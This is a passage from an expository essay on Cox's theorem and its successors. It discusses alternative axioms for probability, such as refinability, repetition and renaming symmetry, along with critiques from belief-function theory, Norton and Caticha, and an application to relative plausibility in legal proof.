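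Let x, y and z be three plausibility values in use. Refinability allows a new proposition C with plausibility x, a subcase B of C with plausibility y given C, and a subcase A of B with plausibility z given B. Regrouping "A and B and C" then proves the associativity equation for x, y and z, even if these values had not occurred in succession before. Two independent subcases with values x and y also show that F(x, y) = F(y, x), since either can come first. Halpern's reasoner uses the values 11/19, 5/11 and 3/5. Under refinability these values can occur in succession, so (3 − δ)/19 would have to equal 3/19.

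This assumption is easier to accept than density, which requires values close to every number, including numbers nobody has had a reason to use. Someone who insists on discussing only twelve cases can still refuse the new subcases, but the refusal is awkward because the reasoner already uses every value involved.

### Infinitesimal probabilities

Refinability and the other assumptions imply Cox's conclusion if a problem has finitely many plausibility values. Arnborg and Sjödin found that the assumptions do not imply it if there are infinitely many values, even if all of them are real numbers.

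An example with infinitesimals shows how this can happen. Let ε be positive but smaller than every ordinary positive fraction. Let the plausibilities be all the values from 0 to 1 that are ratios of polynomials in ε with rational coefficients, such as 1/2, 1/2 + ε and ε². They are ordered and obey the product and sum rules. We can list them in a sequence, and there is another value between any two, so by a theorem of Georg Cantor we can match them, in order, with the ordinary fractions from 0 to 1. If we use those fractions as labels, every plausibility has a real number as its label, and the labels even satisfy the density assumption.

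Yet no rescaling turns these labels into ordinary probabilities. Consider n mutually exclusive propositions, each with the value ε. Together they have the value nε, which is less than 1 for every n. The ordinary probability replacing ε would therefore have to be at most 1/n for every n, which makes it 0, the value for impossible propositions. Cox's theorem excludes infinitesimal plausibilities by requiring F to be continuous on all the real numbers from 0 to 1. This F is continuous on the labels, but any extension to the whole range must jump at the real number that separates the labels of the infinitesimals from the rest. The jump occurs because the product of two infinitesimals is always less than ε, while the product of two larger values exceeds every infinitesimal.

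Arnborg and Sjödin changed the conclusion instead of adding an assumption to exclude these cases too. They proved that if F and S are defined for all the values in the system, those values fit into an ordered field, a number system with an order and the usual four operations of arithmetic. The real numbers are one such field, and the ratios of polynomials in ε are another. The proof adds the missing differences and quotients, much as one constructs fractions from pairs of whole numbers.

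The result, extended probability, lets a proposition have a probability smaller than any positive ordinary fraction without being impossible. Suppose two exclusive propositions have infinitesimal probabilities ε and 2ε, and new information rules out everything else. Their probabilities become 1/3 and 2/3. Ordinary probabilities can serve the same purpose in finite problems, so the choice matters mainly for infinite ones. Arnborg and Sjödin found the usual assumptions that exclude infinitesimals unconvincing. The one possible exception was the assumption that plausibilities are real numbers, and only where people use plausibilities to calculate expected gains.

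### Comparisons before numbers

The mathematician Michael Hardy also started without real numbers, and let plausibilities take values on any ordered scale. His *Scaled Boolean Algebras* (2002) separates the mathematics from the question of why degrees of belief should follow the rules of probability. If A implies B but B does not imply A, B must have the higher value. Negating two propositions must reverse their order, even when the negation is taken within a larger proposition. For example, when a die is rolled, the negation of "a two" within "an even number" is "a four or a six".

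These conditions imply that adding the same exclusive alternative to two propositions preserves their order. Suppose A is less plausible than B, and D excludes both. Negating A and B within "not D" reverses their order, so "neither A nor D" is more plausible than "neither B nor D". Negating these two propositions reverses the order again, so "A or D" is less plausible than "B or D".

That sounds close to a sum rule, but Charles Kraft, John Pratt and Abraham Seidenberg had shown in 1959 that such an ordering need not agree with any probabilities. Five cases are enough. Give a, b, c, d and e the weights 3.99, 0.99, 2.99, 2 and 6, and order all propositions about them by total weight, with one exception. "a, b or c" weighs 7.97 and "d or e" weighs 8, but we call "d or e" the less plausible. No other proposition has a weight between these two, and since they are negations of each other, no further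 alternative can be added to both. The ordering therefore still meets the conditions. It includes these comparisons:

- "b or c" is less plausible than "a".
- "a or b" is less plausible than "c or d".
- "a or c" is less plausible than "b or e".
- "d or e" is less plausible than "a, b or c".

If probabilities agreed with all four, we could add up the inequalities. Each side would contain a, b and c twice and d and e once, so the same total would be less than itself.

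Hardy therefore needed further conditions on the scale to match it with the numbers from 0 to 1. The comparisons are more evident than Cox's functions because they do not presuppose a way to calculate one plausibility from others. The further conditions are less evident, because they concern the richness of the whole scale and not any judgement that a person makes.

### One set of rules for every premise

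Van Horn's 2003 guide kept F, S and real numbers, and required the same functions to apply to every premise. Universality, his version of the density assumption, requires a dense set of permitted plausibility values. For any three values in the set, there must be a premise about three atomic propositions under which the first proposition has the first value, the second has the second value given the first proposition, and the third has the third value given the other two.

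Universality also partly replaces Cox's use of differentiation. Van Horn assumes only that S never increases, and proves that it is strictly decreasing and continuous. Since S(S(x)) = x, S cannot give the same result for two different values, so it is strictly decreasing. For the same reason, every plausibility value is the result of applying S to some value. A jump in a decreasing function would leave a gap in its results, but the plausibility values have no gaps, so S is continuous.

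If S is continuous and decreasing, there is a single value a with S(a) = a, which is the plausibility of a proposition that is as plausible as its negation. Once the product rule holds on some scale w, we can choose the power r so that w(a)ʳ = 1/2. Jeff Paris had already shown, without differentiation, that the only solution of the equation for S is then S(x) = 1 − x.

Van Horn also checked that the requirements are consistent. Ordinary probability distributions satisfy them if we treat each distribution as a premise and learn new facts by conditioning on them. Universality is mathematically almost the same as density, but his argument that rules of logic should apply to any subject is a better reason to accept it than its being required for a proof.

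### From propositions to quantities

Dupré and Tipler wanted a proof that didn't assume density or continuity. *New Axioms for Rigorous Bayesian Probability* (2009) gives one by extending the theory from propositions to unknown quantities. Their 2006 preprint, *The Cox Theorem Unknowns and Plausible Value*, uses the example of Beethoven's weight at noon on his fifth birthday. Given what we know about five-year-olds, 45 pounds is a reasonable estimate and 1,000 is not.

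Write V(Q | X) for the plausible value of a quantity Q given a premise X. The indicator I_A of a proposition A is the quantity that equals 1 if A is true and 0 if it is false, and the plausibility of A is the plausible value of its indicator. The rules of probability follow from these assumptions:

- **Rescaling:** V(aQ + b | X) = a × V(Q | X) + b for any numbers a and b. Someone whose best estimate of the temperature is 20 degrees Celsius should also estimate 68 degrees Fahrenheit.
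- **Order:** if X implies that Q is no greater than R, then V(Q | X) is no greater than V(R | X).
- **The Cox axiom:** for fixed B and X, V(Q × I_B | X) depends on Q only through V(Q | B ∧ X).

The sum rule takes one step. The indicator of ¬A is 1 − I_A, so its plausible value is 1 minus that of A. For the product rule, let r be the plausibility of A given B ∧ X. The known number r has the same plausible value on that premise as I_A does, so the Cox axiom lets us replace I_A by r:

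V(I_A × I_B | X) = V(r × I_B | X) = r × V(I_B | X).

Since I_A × I_B is the indicator of "A and B", this is the product rule. In Laplace's urn example, a ticket that pays £1 if urns 2 and 3 are both white has a plausible value of 50p once we know that urn 3 is white. We may therefore exchange it beforehand for a ticket that pays exactly 50p if urn 3 is white, which has a plausible value of 1/2 × 2/3, or a third of a pound.

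The proof needs no common F, because it deals with one B and one premise at a time. It therefore covers a single finite problem and excludes Halpern's reasoner directly. In the fourth group of cases, the first case has plausibility 3/5 given the first or second. Replacing the first case's indicator with 3/5 gives 3/5 × 5/19 = 3/19, but Halpern's reasoner assigns (3 − δ)/19.

Dupré and Tipler call the proof trivial and regard that as a merit, but the assumptions about quantities are much stronger than they look. For example, they rule out estimating every quantity by its median, although the median is a reasonable estimate. The median is the middle value when the equally probable cases are put in order, or the midpoint of the middle two if the number of cases is even. This method satisfies the assumptions about rescaling and order. Suppose there are four equally probable cases, and B is true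 in the first three. One quantity equals 1, 2 and 3 in those three cases, and another equals 2 in all of them. Given B, both have median 2. Multiplied by the indicator of B, they equal 1, 2, 3, 0 and 2, 2, 2, 0, whose medians are 1.5 and 2, so the method violates the Cox axiom.

The averages satisfy the axiom, since both products average 1.5. So the axiom selects averages from among the reasonable ways to estimate a quantity, and someone who does not already think in averages may ask why. For propositions alone, Cox's original assumption about "and" seems more obvious. But with the stronger axiom, we don't have to worry about which plausibilities occur, because known numbers supply every value the proof needs.

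### Starting from "or"

In *Foundations of Inference* (2012), the physicists Kevin Knuth and John Skilling reversed the order of Cox's derivation. They began with "or" and derived addition before multiplication, without using negation, continuity or differentiation.

They assume that if A is less plausible than B, then "A or C" is less plausible than "B or C" whenever C excludes both. Combining alternatives is also associative, because "A or B or C" means the same however we group it. To set the scale, they take many exclusive alternatives of equal plausibility and assign 1 to one of them, 2 to two together, 3 to three together, and so on. They then find the value of any other alternative by comparing copies of it with these standard ones. If seven exclusive alternatives as plausible as it are together more plausible than three standard ones but less plausible than four, its value lies between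 3/7 and 4/7. Using more copies narrows the range.

On this scale, values for exclusive alternatives add. The product rule then follows from two requirements on a chain of premises. Adding alternatives must work the same way at each link, and the result must not depend on how the links are grouped.

Order and grouping are simpler ideas than smooth functions, which is a clear improvement over Cox. But the proof also requires a supply of copies, which is much the same requirement as refinability, and enough copies of any possible alternative must eventually outweigh any other alternative. The values with ε respect order and grouping, but no number of copies of ε outweighs 1/2. In a finite problem we can replace such values with ordinary ones, but to get a single scale for all problems we have to exclude them by a separate assumption.

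### Two dice thrown repeatedly

The statisticians Alexander Terenin and David Draper objected that many of the correct proofs did not apply even to a pair of fair dice. They wanted a theorem that covered both such cases and infinite ones in *Rigorizing and Extending the Cox-Jaynes Derivation of Probability* (2015). They later retitled the paper *Cox's Theorem and the Jaynesian Interpretation of Probability*.

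The dice have 36 equally probable outcomes. If queries and premises concern only the outcome of one throw, every plausibility is a fraction with a denominator of at most 36. There are 397 such fractions from 0 to 1, and none lies strictly between 0 and 1/36, so the density assumption fails. Many triples of values are missing too. "The dice match", "the total is seven" and "the first die shows a six" each have probability 1/6, but no chain of propositions about one throw has the values 1/6, 1/6, 1/6. Each step would have to leave a sixth of the remaining outcomes, and two steps already reduce 36 outcomes to 1.

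Terenin and Draper replaced density with consistency over repeated events, which requires the same F to work when we combine separate repetitions of a problem. Three throws of a pair of dice have 36 × 36 × 36 = 46,656 outcomes. The dice match on the first throw in 7,776 of them. In 1,296 of those the second throw totals seven, and in 216 of those the first die shows a six on the third throw. Each number is a sixth of the one before, so the missing chain exists. Both groupings give 1/216, as F(1/36, 1/6) or F(1/6, 1/36).

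Adding more throws closes the gaps between the available probabilities. The probability of not throwing two double sixes in a row with two throws is 1295/1296. If we repeat this pair of throws k times, the probability of never succeeding is (1295/1296)ᵏ, and as k grows it falls towards 0 in steps smaller than 1/1296. Longer runs of double sixes give even smaller steps. Halpern's example also fails once repetition is allowed, since three separate copies of his problem, with suitable premises, give 11/19, 5/11 and 3/5 in succession.

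The complaint about dice is a fair objection to any theorem that needs density but allows only premises about the outcome of one throw. Van Horn could answer that his premises may describe loaded dice, whose probabilities can take any value. Even so, throwing the dice again is a more familiar idea than a set of values without gaps, and it seems hard to accept F for one throw but reject it for three.

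Terenin nevertheless withdrew the paper on 8 February 2020, citing a "critical error" that could not be repaired without completely changing the framework. The notice does not identify the faulty step. One suspicious claim is that F can be *proved* to be strictly increasing. The three-valued scale, which gives every undecided proposition the value 1/2, still works after any finite number of repetitions. Two undecided propositions about separate throws are jointly undecided, so F(1/2, 1/2) is still 1/2. Repetition alone therefore does not make F strictly increasing, although it can supply missing triples.

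The paper also aimed to establish countable additivity, which extends the sum rule to an infinite sequence of exclusive propositions, so that the probability that one of them is true is the infinite sum of their probabilities. Terenin and Draper assumed that when each proposition in a sequence implies the next, their plausibilities approach the plausibility that at least one of them is true. Countable additivity follows from the finite sum rule when this assumption is applied to the sequence "A₁", "A₁ or A₂", "A₁, A₂ or A₃" and so on, so the assumption is almost a restatement of the conclusion.

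The finite rules are often sufficient. For example, the probabilities that the first double six comes on throw 1, 2, 3 and so on have partial sums that approach 1. The probability that a double six comes eventually can't be less than any of these partial sums, so it must be 1. A rule for infinite sums makes a difference if we try to make all positive integers equally probable. Each integer then has ordinary probability 0, so the infinite sum is 0, although some integer is certain to be chosen.

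Suppose two people independently choose integers in this way. Whatever the first number is, only finitely many integers are no larger, so the second number is larger with probability 1. If we could average over the first person's choices, the second number would be larger with probability 1 overall, but the same argument makes the first number larger with probability 1. Conglomerability, the requirement that a probability always lie within the range of the probabilities being averaged, excludes this lottery.

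In a 2015 addition to the manuscript with Sjödin, Arnborg calls violations of conglomerability absurd, but wonders whether this is "just unwillingness to change habits". Arnborg and Sjödin cite a 1984 proof by Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane that conglomerability implies countable additivity for real-valued probabilities. Conglomerability may be a more persuasive starting point than countable additivity, since it concerns reasoning from cases rather than the behavior of infinite sums. With infinitesimals, one can instead give each integer a positive probability.

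### Urns with N cases

In a 2017 paper on what they called the "intuition gap" in Cox's theorem, Aubrey Clayton and Tom Waddington replaced the density assumption with invariance under renaming, which requires the plausibility to stay the same when the propositional symbols in a query and its premise are consistently exchanged for others. This turns Jaynes's relabelling argument into a formal assumption. According to Van Horn, they could then prove density and the strictness of F without having to solve equations for F and S.

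Their main tool is the N-urn, in which the premise is that exactly one of N symbols is true and the query is that the true one is among a chosen m of them. Renaming the symbols can turn any choice of m into any other while leaving the premise equivalent, so the plausibility is a function h(m, N) of m and N alone. By the implication ordering, it rises with m.

Now suppose we learn that the true symbol is among k of the N, and these k include our m. The other symbols are false. If they no longer matter, what remains is a k-urn, so

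F(h(k, N), h(m, k)) = h(m, N).

Next, we combine the urn with an unrelated urn of c cases. Every original case splits into c symmetric ones, but the plausibility of the original query should not change, so h(m, N) = h(cm, cN). Hence h depends only on the ratio m/N, and giving two ratios a common denominator shows that the larger one is more plausible. We may therefore use the classical ratio m/N itself as the plausibility, and the equation for F becomes the product rule, k/N × m/k = m/N.

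The urns also provide the triples that Cox needed. For any three fractions a/b, c/d and e/f between 0 and 1, we can start with bdf cases and narrow them to adf, then acf, then ace, which keeps a/b, c/d and e/f of the cases in turn. For the triple 1/6, 1/6, 1/6 this means starting with 216 cases, whereas the dice gave only 36.

The table compares what these theorems assume and how far they reach.

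| Theorem | Real-valued plausibility | Continuity | Density | A single finite problem | Countable additivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arnborg and Sjödin | Not required | Not required | Replaced by refinability | Covered | Not derived |
| Hardy | Not required | Replaced by conditions on the scale | Replaced by conditions on the scale | Covered if the scale is rich enough | Not derived |
| Van Horn (2003) | Assumed | Assumed for F, proved for S | Assumed | Covered if premises can vary freely | Not derived |
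| Dupré and Tipler | Assumed | Not required | Not required | Covered | Not derived |
| Knuth and Skilling | Assumed | Not required | Replaced by repeated copies | Covered with added copies | Not derived |
| Terenin and Draper (withdrawn) | Assumed | Assumed for sequences | Replaced by repetition | Claimed | Claimed |
| Clayton and Waddington | Assumed | Kept for F | Proved | Covered with added urns | Not derived |

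The renaming assumption is more evident than the density assumption, and probably than any of the other replacements. Whether a conclusion follows from a premise never depends on which letters stand for the propositions, and it would be odd if degrees of support did. The drawback, as with Jaynes's relabelling argument, is that the premise must contain everything relevant.

Renaming replaces only part of Cox's theorem. Van Horn counts eleven assumptions in Clayton and Waddington's version, which still include real-valued plausibility. Clayton and Waddington derive the classical ratio only for N-urns. The premise that a book has *at most* one of three colours is not an N-urn, because no renaming can exchange "none of these" with a colour.

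## Whether plausibility must be a single number

Most of the theorems that followed Halpern's counterexample still represent the plausibility of a proposition by one real number. Real numbers are ordered, so any two propositions can be compared. Cox-style proofs usually also assume that the plausibility of "not A" depends only on the plausibility of A, and that the plausibility of "A and B" depends only on the plausibility of B and the plausibility of A given B. Statisticians and philosophers have disputed these premises since the 1970s. Van Horn defended all of them in his 2003 guide, and in 2007 the philosopher John Norton argued against each one.

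### Belief functions

The best-known rival is the theory of belief functions, which the statistician Glenn Shafer set out in *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence* (1976), extending work by A. P. Dempster from the 1960s. In *Constructive Probability*, Shafer explains the idea as breaking complicated evidence into independent parts, judging each separately, and combining the judgements by formal rules.

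Suppose a witness reports that A is false, and the witness has an 80 per cent chance of being reliable. A reliable witness reports the truth. An unreliable one may say anything, so the report would give no information about A. *Belief in Belief Functions* (Laskey, 2013) describes the general pattern. The probabilities apply to an auxiliary question, here whether the witness is reliable, and each answer is compatible with some of the possibilities we care about. The belief in a proposition, written Bel, is the total probability of the answers under which the evidence proves it. So Bel(¬A) is 0.8, Bel(A) is 0, and the other 0.2 is uncommitted.

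With no witness, nothing proves A or ¬A, so both beliefs are 0. Bel(A) is therefore 0 with or without the witness, but Bel(¬A) is 0.8 with the witness and 0 without. Cox's negation function S would have to satisfy both S(0) = 0.8 and S(0) = 0, so no such function exists.

The number 1 − Bel(¬A) measures how far the evidence is from ruling out A. Writers on belief functions call it "plausibility", but we use that word more broadly, so we will call it the upper value of A. The table adds a second, independent witness, who is 60 per cent reliable and says that A is true.

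| Evidence | Bel(A) | Bel(¬A) | Uncommitted | Range for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No witness | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 to 1 |
| First witness only | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 to 0.2 |
| Both witnesses | 0.23 | 0.62 | 0.15 | 0.23 to 0.38 |

The witnesses contradict each other, so they can't both be reliable. The probability that only the first is reliable is 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, that only the second is reliable is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, and that neither is reliable is 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. Dividing each by their total, 0.52, gives the last row. This calculation follows Dempster's rule of combination. *Statistical Evidence and Belief Functions*, Seidenfeld's 1978 comments on Shafer, concentrates on this rule because it takes the place of Bayesian conditioning.

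A Bayesian needs two more numbers: the probability of A before the report, and how often an unreliable witness says "not A". Suppose an unreliable witness says "A" or "not A" with equal probability. If A had probability 1/2 beforehand, the first witness's report raises the probability of ¬A to 0.45/0.5 = 0.9. If A had probability 0.9 beforehand, the probability of ¬A rises only to 0.09/0.18 = 0.5, and the surprising report lowers the probability that the witness is reliable from 0.8 to 0.44. The belief function leaves that reliability at 0.8 because, as Laskey points out, it does not condition on evidence for which nobody has specified probabilities. The 0.8 therefore measures how much the report proves by itself, and a better-informed person could give ¬A a lower probability.

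The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that ordinary probabilities are a special case of belief functions. A belief function is an ordinary probability when no belief is uncommitted. If we describe A by a pair of numbers, its belief a and its upper value b, negation becomes a function again, taking (a, b) to (1 − b, 1 − a). Van Horn accordingly treated the negation premise and the use of a single number as one issue. If the plausibilities of A and ¬A can vary independently, a theory needs two numbers for each proposition.

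### Whether evidence for A counts against "not A"

In May 1999, Smets challenged the negation premise directly on the mailing list where Snow and Halpern had argued about associativity. In *About Cox approach*, he complained that Jaynes had asserted the premise without justifying it (Smets, 1999). Smets, who had developed his own version of belief functions, accepted that beliefs in A and ¬A can't add up to more than 1, but not that one belief determines the other.

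In Smets's example, an unseen man behind a door coughs. Coughing is very common among people without lung cancer and even more common among people with it. The cough should therefore slightly raise the belief that the man has lung cancer, but Smets did not think it should lower the belief that the man doesn't have it.

Van Horn answered that exactly one of A and ¬A is true, so evidence for one is evidence against the other. Raising one without lowering the other would make sense only if both could be true. Laskey replied that, before the cough, the belief in lung cancer might be 0.000001 and the belief in its absence 0.95, with the rest uncommitted. After the cough, the belief in lung cancer could rise to 0.00001 while the belief in its absence stayed at 0.95, because the increase comes from the uncommitted part. Laskey also gave an example from deductive logic, where neither a conjecture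 nor its negation has a proof until someone settles the question. If 1 means proved and 0 means unproved, a proof of the conjecture raises its value from 0 to 1 and leaves its negation at 0.

Van Horn then limited his argument to theories that use a single number, and asked what problem the second number solved. Snow (1999), in *smets on cox*, thought that Cox had never claimed that one number describes a belief completely. Snow compared a one-number description to a shadow, which loses something of the solid object.

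Laskey's example answers the charge of contradiction, but it also shows that belief in Shafer's sense is a different quantity from Cox's plausibility. A belief of 0 may mean that the evidence refutes A or only that it fails to prove A, whereas the implication ordering puts a contradiction strictly below anything that is still possible. Adding the upper value separates those two cases, but it doesn't separate every pair of propositions that the implication ordering ranks. With Laplace's three urns, if we commit no belief to any particular urn, "urn 1 is black" and "urn 1 or urn 2 is black" both have belief 0 and upper value 1, although the first implies the second and not the reverse.

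### Ranges that can't be ranked

Another approach keeps the rules of probability but uses a set of probability distributions instead of one. This avoids the difficulty with the urns, because every distribution that gives each urn some probability makes "urn 1 or urn 2" more probable than "urn 1". However, it gives up comparability, since the distributions in the set can disagree about which of two propositions is more probable.

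Suppose the distributions in the set give A probabilities from 0.3 to 0.8, and a fair coin has a 0.5 chance of landing heads. Some distributions make A more probable than heads, and others make it less probable. A and heads are not equally plausible, because if they were, raising the coin's chance of heads to 0.51 would make heads more plausible than A. The distributions would still disagree, since 0.51 is also inside the range.

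Norton's *Probability Disassembled* (2007) compares two propositions, one with the plausibility range 0.01 to 0.99 and the other with the range 0.49 to 0.51. Both ranges are symmetric about 1/2, so each proposition has the same range as its negation. If the first proposition were more plausible than the second, its negation would have to be less plausible than the second's negation. But the negations have the same two ranges as the propositions, so the first negation would also have to be more plausible than the second. Calling the propositions equally plausible avoids the contradiction but ignores the width of the ranges, which was supposed to carry information about the evidence.

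Van Horn reported that Jaynes defended comparability on pragmatic grounds, and added arguments of his own. One was that we measure time, distance, temperature and every other magnitude with real numbers. This makes a single number a reasonable first choice, but the argument assumes that plausibility is one magnitude. Norton replied that two quantities can have numerical values and still not be comparable. For example, 100 degrees Celsius is neither more nor less than 100 degrees Baumé, a measure of specific gravity.

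Norton thought evidence could differ so much in kind that the degrees of support it gives can't be compared. Let H be the hypothesis that radium-221 has a half-life of 30 seconds, and E the observation that a particular atom decayed within 30 seconds. Given H, physical law makes the probability of E 1/2. But no law determines how strongly E supports H, because considering other half-lives means considering different physics. The example shows that a premise may fail to determine a number. It is weaker evidence that the two degrees of support are incomparable, since a fuller premise, listing possible half-lives and their probabilities, would permit the comparison.

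Van Horn also argued that a single number is the simplest option and lets people decide by maximising expected utility. Suppose a ticket costs 50p and pays £1 if A is true. If A's plausibility is a range from 0.3 to 0.8, the ticket's expected value is anywhere from 30p to 80p, so the range doesn't determine whether to buy it. This is a real drawback of ranges, but Smets held that such arguments justify probabilities for decisions and not for beliefs. When someone has to bet, his method divides the uncommitted belief equally among the possibilities. If A has belief 0.3 and ¬A has belief 0.2, half of the remaining 0.5 goes to each, and A gets a betting probability of 0.55.

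The pragmatic defence therefore shows that people need a ranking when they act, but not that the evidence supplies one. Keynes had already accepted that a person may decide on a whim whether to take an umbrella. Van Horn's 2017 theorem does not assume that any two plausibilities can be compared.

### Ignorance

Shafer also argued that probabilities can't represent ignorance. Most people have no evidence about whether there is life around the star Sirius. Dividing probability equally between life and no life gives life a probability of 1/2, but dividing it equally among life, planets without life, and no planets gives life 1/3. A belief function gives life a belief of 0 for either list of possibilities.

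Van Horn replied that the two lists contain different information. The second omits life without planets, so whoever uses it knows that life requires planets. That removes the inconsistency, but people who already knew this should have given life a probability of 1/3 from the start. That probability would fall further as they wrote down other things that life requires. Smets's method has the same difficulty when someone has to bet, because dividing the uncommitted belief equally gives life a probability of 1/2 on the first list and 1/3 on the second.

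Critics also object that a single number can't distinguish ignorance from knowledge. *Bayesian Networks and Belief Functions* contains an example from Smets, who writes a proposition on one piece of paper and its negation on another without revealing either. Symmetry gives the statement on each paper a probability of 1/2, the same as heads on a coin known to be fair, although we know much more about the coin.

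Van Horn's answer was to assign probabilities to probabilities, an approach that Laskey also preferred to belief functions. If one coin is known to be fair and another's chance of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the probability of heads on the first toss is 1/2 for both. After ten heads in a row, it is still 1/2 for the fair coin but 11/12 for the other. So each plausibility can be a single number, and the difference in knowledge still appears in the plausibilities of other propositions and in how plausibilities change with new evidence.

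Norton objects that a symmetric prior doesn't represent ignorance. If the initial plausibilities of E and of "H and E" are fixed, the product rule fixes the plausibility of H given E. A reasoner who treats every bias of a coin as equally probable is thus already committed to a probability of 11/12 for heads on the next toss after ten heads in a row. Norton called the initial plausibilities a catalogue of every relation of support between propositions. He is right, so even a symmetric Bayesian prior determines how strongly one proposition supports another.

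*Ignorance and Indifference* (Norton, 2008) argues that complete ignorance gives the same degree, I, to every proposition that logic alone doesn't settle. Norton's first argument starts from Keynes's example of a man who may live in Great Britain, Ireland or France. Each of the three gets I because we have no reason to prefer any of them. The British Isles (Great Britain or Ireland) also get I because we have no reason to prefer them to France. The combined proposition then has the same degree as each of its parts, so the degrees do not add. On this view, the principle of indifference is sound, and the contradictions come from insisting that ignorance must be a probability distribution.

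One could object that one list of countries is the right one to use, so Norton turned to a version of the wine and water problem in which the ratio of water to wine lies between 1/2 and 2. The ratio of wine to water has the same range, so swapping the words "wine" and "water" turns either description into the other. The probability that there is more water than wine is 2/3 if the first ratio is uniformly distributed and 1/3 if the second is. Symmetry alone permits a probability of 1/2 here, but it excludes both uniform distributions. Norton then proved that several such symmetries together can rule out every probability distribution, as Jaynes had suggested.

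His other argument uses two code books. Sixteen code numbers stand for all the logically distinct propositions about "land" and "sea", and the second book assigns to each number the negation of what it means in the first. Someone who is completely ignorant, Norton argued, would not change any degree of belief on learning that the second book was in use. Every open proposition therefore has the same degree as its negation. "Land and sea" implies "sea", and "not sea" implies "not both", so in order of plausibility we have

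land and sea ≤ sea = not sea ≤ not both = land and sea.

All four must be equal, and the same reasoning extends to the rest.

The weak step in Norton's argument is the exchange of books. In the first book, code 2 means "land and sea" and code 6 means "sea", so 2 implies 6. In the second, 2 means "not both" and 6 means "not sea", so 6 implies 2. Norton assumes that the ignorant person knows these logical connections, which distinguish the books. He thought it enough that both books cover the same propositions and that exchanging the books twice restores the original. But his exchange reverses implication, whereas Jaynes's relabelling exchanges the simple propositions and preserves it.

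Starting from complete ignorance also causes a problem for learning. If learning "land" gives "sea" some plausibility v, then the plausibility of "land and sea" is F(I, v), which equals I in the ignorance state. But F(I, 1) = I as well, where 1 stands for certainty, so if F is strictly increasing, v must be 1. The same calculation makes "not sea" certain too. Norton recognised that his ignorance state was incompatible with this way of learning and took this as a reason to restrict the Bayesian rules, but a defender of Cox can equally reject the ignorance state instead.

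### Whether two values determine a conjunction

Norton disputed the conjunction premise in 2007, remarking that it seems harmless only to people who already expect the product rule. His counterexample is a scale with two values between impossibility and certainty, "Low" for probabilities below 1/2 and "High" for those above.

Suppose someone draws a ball at random from ten numbered 1 to 10. "At most 9" is High, and given that, "at most 8" is High. Both are true with probability 8/10, which is High. "At most 6" is also High, and given that, "at most 4" has probability 4/6, which is High. But both are true with probability 4/10, which is Low. The pair High, High can therefore give either High or Low, so no F exists.

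People often speak of plausibility in such coarse terms, but the scale in this example discards information needed to grade the conjunction, and someone using it has to consult finer probabilities to find out which label applies. The example refutes the claim that every reasonable way of grading plausibility has an F, but it doesn't provide rules that could replace the product rule.

The scale does have a negation function, which exchanges High and Low, so the two premises are separate. By contrast, the upper values of belief functions have no negation function S, but they follow the product rule. Under Dempster's rule, the upper value of "A and B" is the upper value of B multiplied by that of A given B. Norton concluded more generally that the components of probability theory are independent and that people should use each one only where the facts of the subject justify it. He compared attempts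 to prove probability universal with the old attempts to prove Euclid's parallel postulate, whose denial led to other geometries and not to a contradiction.

### Caticha's reply

In *Quantifying Rational Belief* (2009), Caticha answered Norton partly by narrowing the subject. He agreed that no single number captures everything about our relation to a statement, since we can also rank statements by how much we want them to be true or how relevant they are. He claimed only that one number can measure the *intensity* of rational belief, and he regarded this as close to a tautology because an intensity is by definition something that can only be greater or smaller.

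Caticha's definition deals well with one of Norton's examples, in which three hypotheses score differently on three virtues, such as simplicity and scope. Each hypothesis beats another on two of the three virtues, so ranking them by majority produces a cycle. Caticha can say that a majority vote among virtues is not an intensity of belief. But a definition can't show that evidence always produces an intensity, any more than defining "altitude" shows that every object has one. Caticha supported the definition with the practical aim of designing one quantitative scheme for all subjects, and said its success would depend on its usefulness.

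Caticha also replaced Cox's premises about "not" and "and". He assumed that the plausibility of "A or B" is a smooth function of four plausibilities: those of A and of B, and those of each given the other. When A and B exclude each other, the last two take the fixed value for impossibility, so the function depends only on the first two. Because "A or B or C" can be grouped in different ways, these plausibilities add after a rescaling, as in Knuth and Skilling's proof. For "and", Caticha again started with all four plausibilities instead of choosing two, and derived the product rule from the way "and" distributes over "or".

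This answers the complaint that Cox chose the inputs for "and" arbitrarily, but not Shafer's objection. In the belief function for the three urns, "urn 1" and "urn 2" each have belief 0, and so does "urn 1 or urn 2". "Urn 1 or urn 2" and "urn 3" also each have belief 0, but it is certain that one or the other is true. So the belief in an "or" statement isn't a function of the beliefs in its parts either. Norton had already shown that a strictly increasing rule for "or" is equivalent to a rule for negation applied within any proposition. Caticha's derivation doesn't mention S, but anyone who rejects S for Shafer's reasons will also reject the function for "or" that replaces it.

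### Plausibility in court

Lazic (2026), in *Relative Plausibility Versus Probabilism*, applies Cox's theorem to a dispute about legal proof. According to Allen and Pardo's relative plausibility theory, courts compare the prosecution's explanation of the evidence with the defence's and ask whether one is sufficiently more plausible. Lazic argues that this describes the court's task and that probability theory provides a way to carry it out. If judgements of plausibility are coherent, relative plausibility is the ratio of the two explanations' probabilities given the evidence.

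Lazic says that plausibilities must at least allow ordering and are naturally represented by real numbers, which "does not yet commit us to probability theory". This is true, but Lazic assumes comparability without defending it. The coherence requirements that follow include respect for logic, independence from the order of reasoning, and equal treatment of equivalent states of knowledge, but neither F nor S. The logical requirement is that a proposition and its negation can't both be true. Belief functions satisfy it, since a belief of 1 in A requires a belief of 0 in ¬A. Dempster's rule also gives the same result whichever witness testifies first. So the listed requirements do not lead to probability without the premises that Shafer and Norton dispute. Lazic mentions belief functions once, as an alternative, but does not discuss this difference.

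Even if we grant Cox's premises, his theorem does not fix the ratios of plausibility that Lazic needs, because it allows rescaling that preserves order but not ratios. If one explanation is twice as probable as the other, squaring both probabilities makes it four times as plausible on an equally acceptable scale. Relative plausibility equals the ratio of probabilities only after we have chosen probability as the scale, and "sufficiently more plausible" has no fixed meaning before that.

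The ratio also leaves out other explanations, since Lazic's defence hypothesis is not the negation of the prosecution's. This matters when a civil plaintiff must establish two independent claims, each with probability 0.7. Both are true with probability 0.49, so the odds that both are true, against at least one being false, are 0.49 to 0.51. Lazic instead multiplies the odds on each claim, 0.7/0.3 × 0.7/0.3, and gets about 5.4 in the plaintiff's favour. That figure compares 0.49 with the 0.09 probability that both claims are false, and omits the 0.42 probability that exactly one is true.

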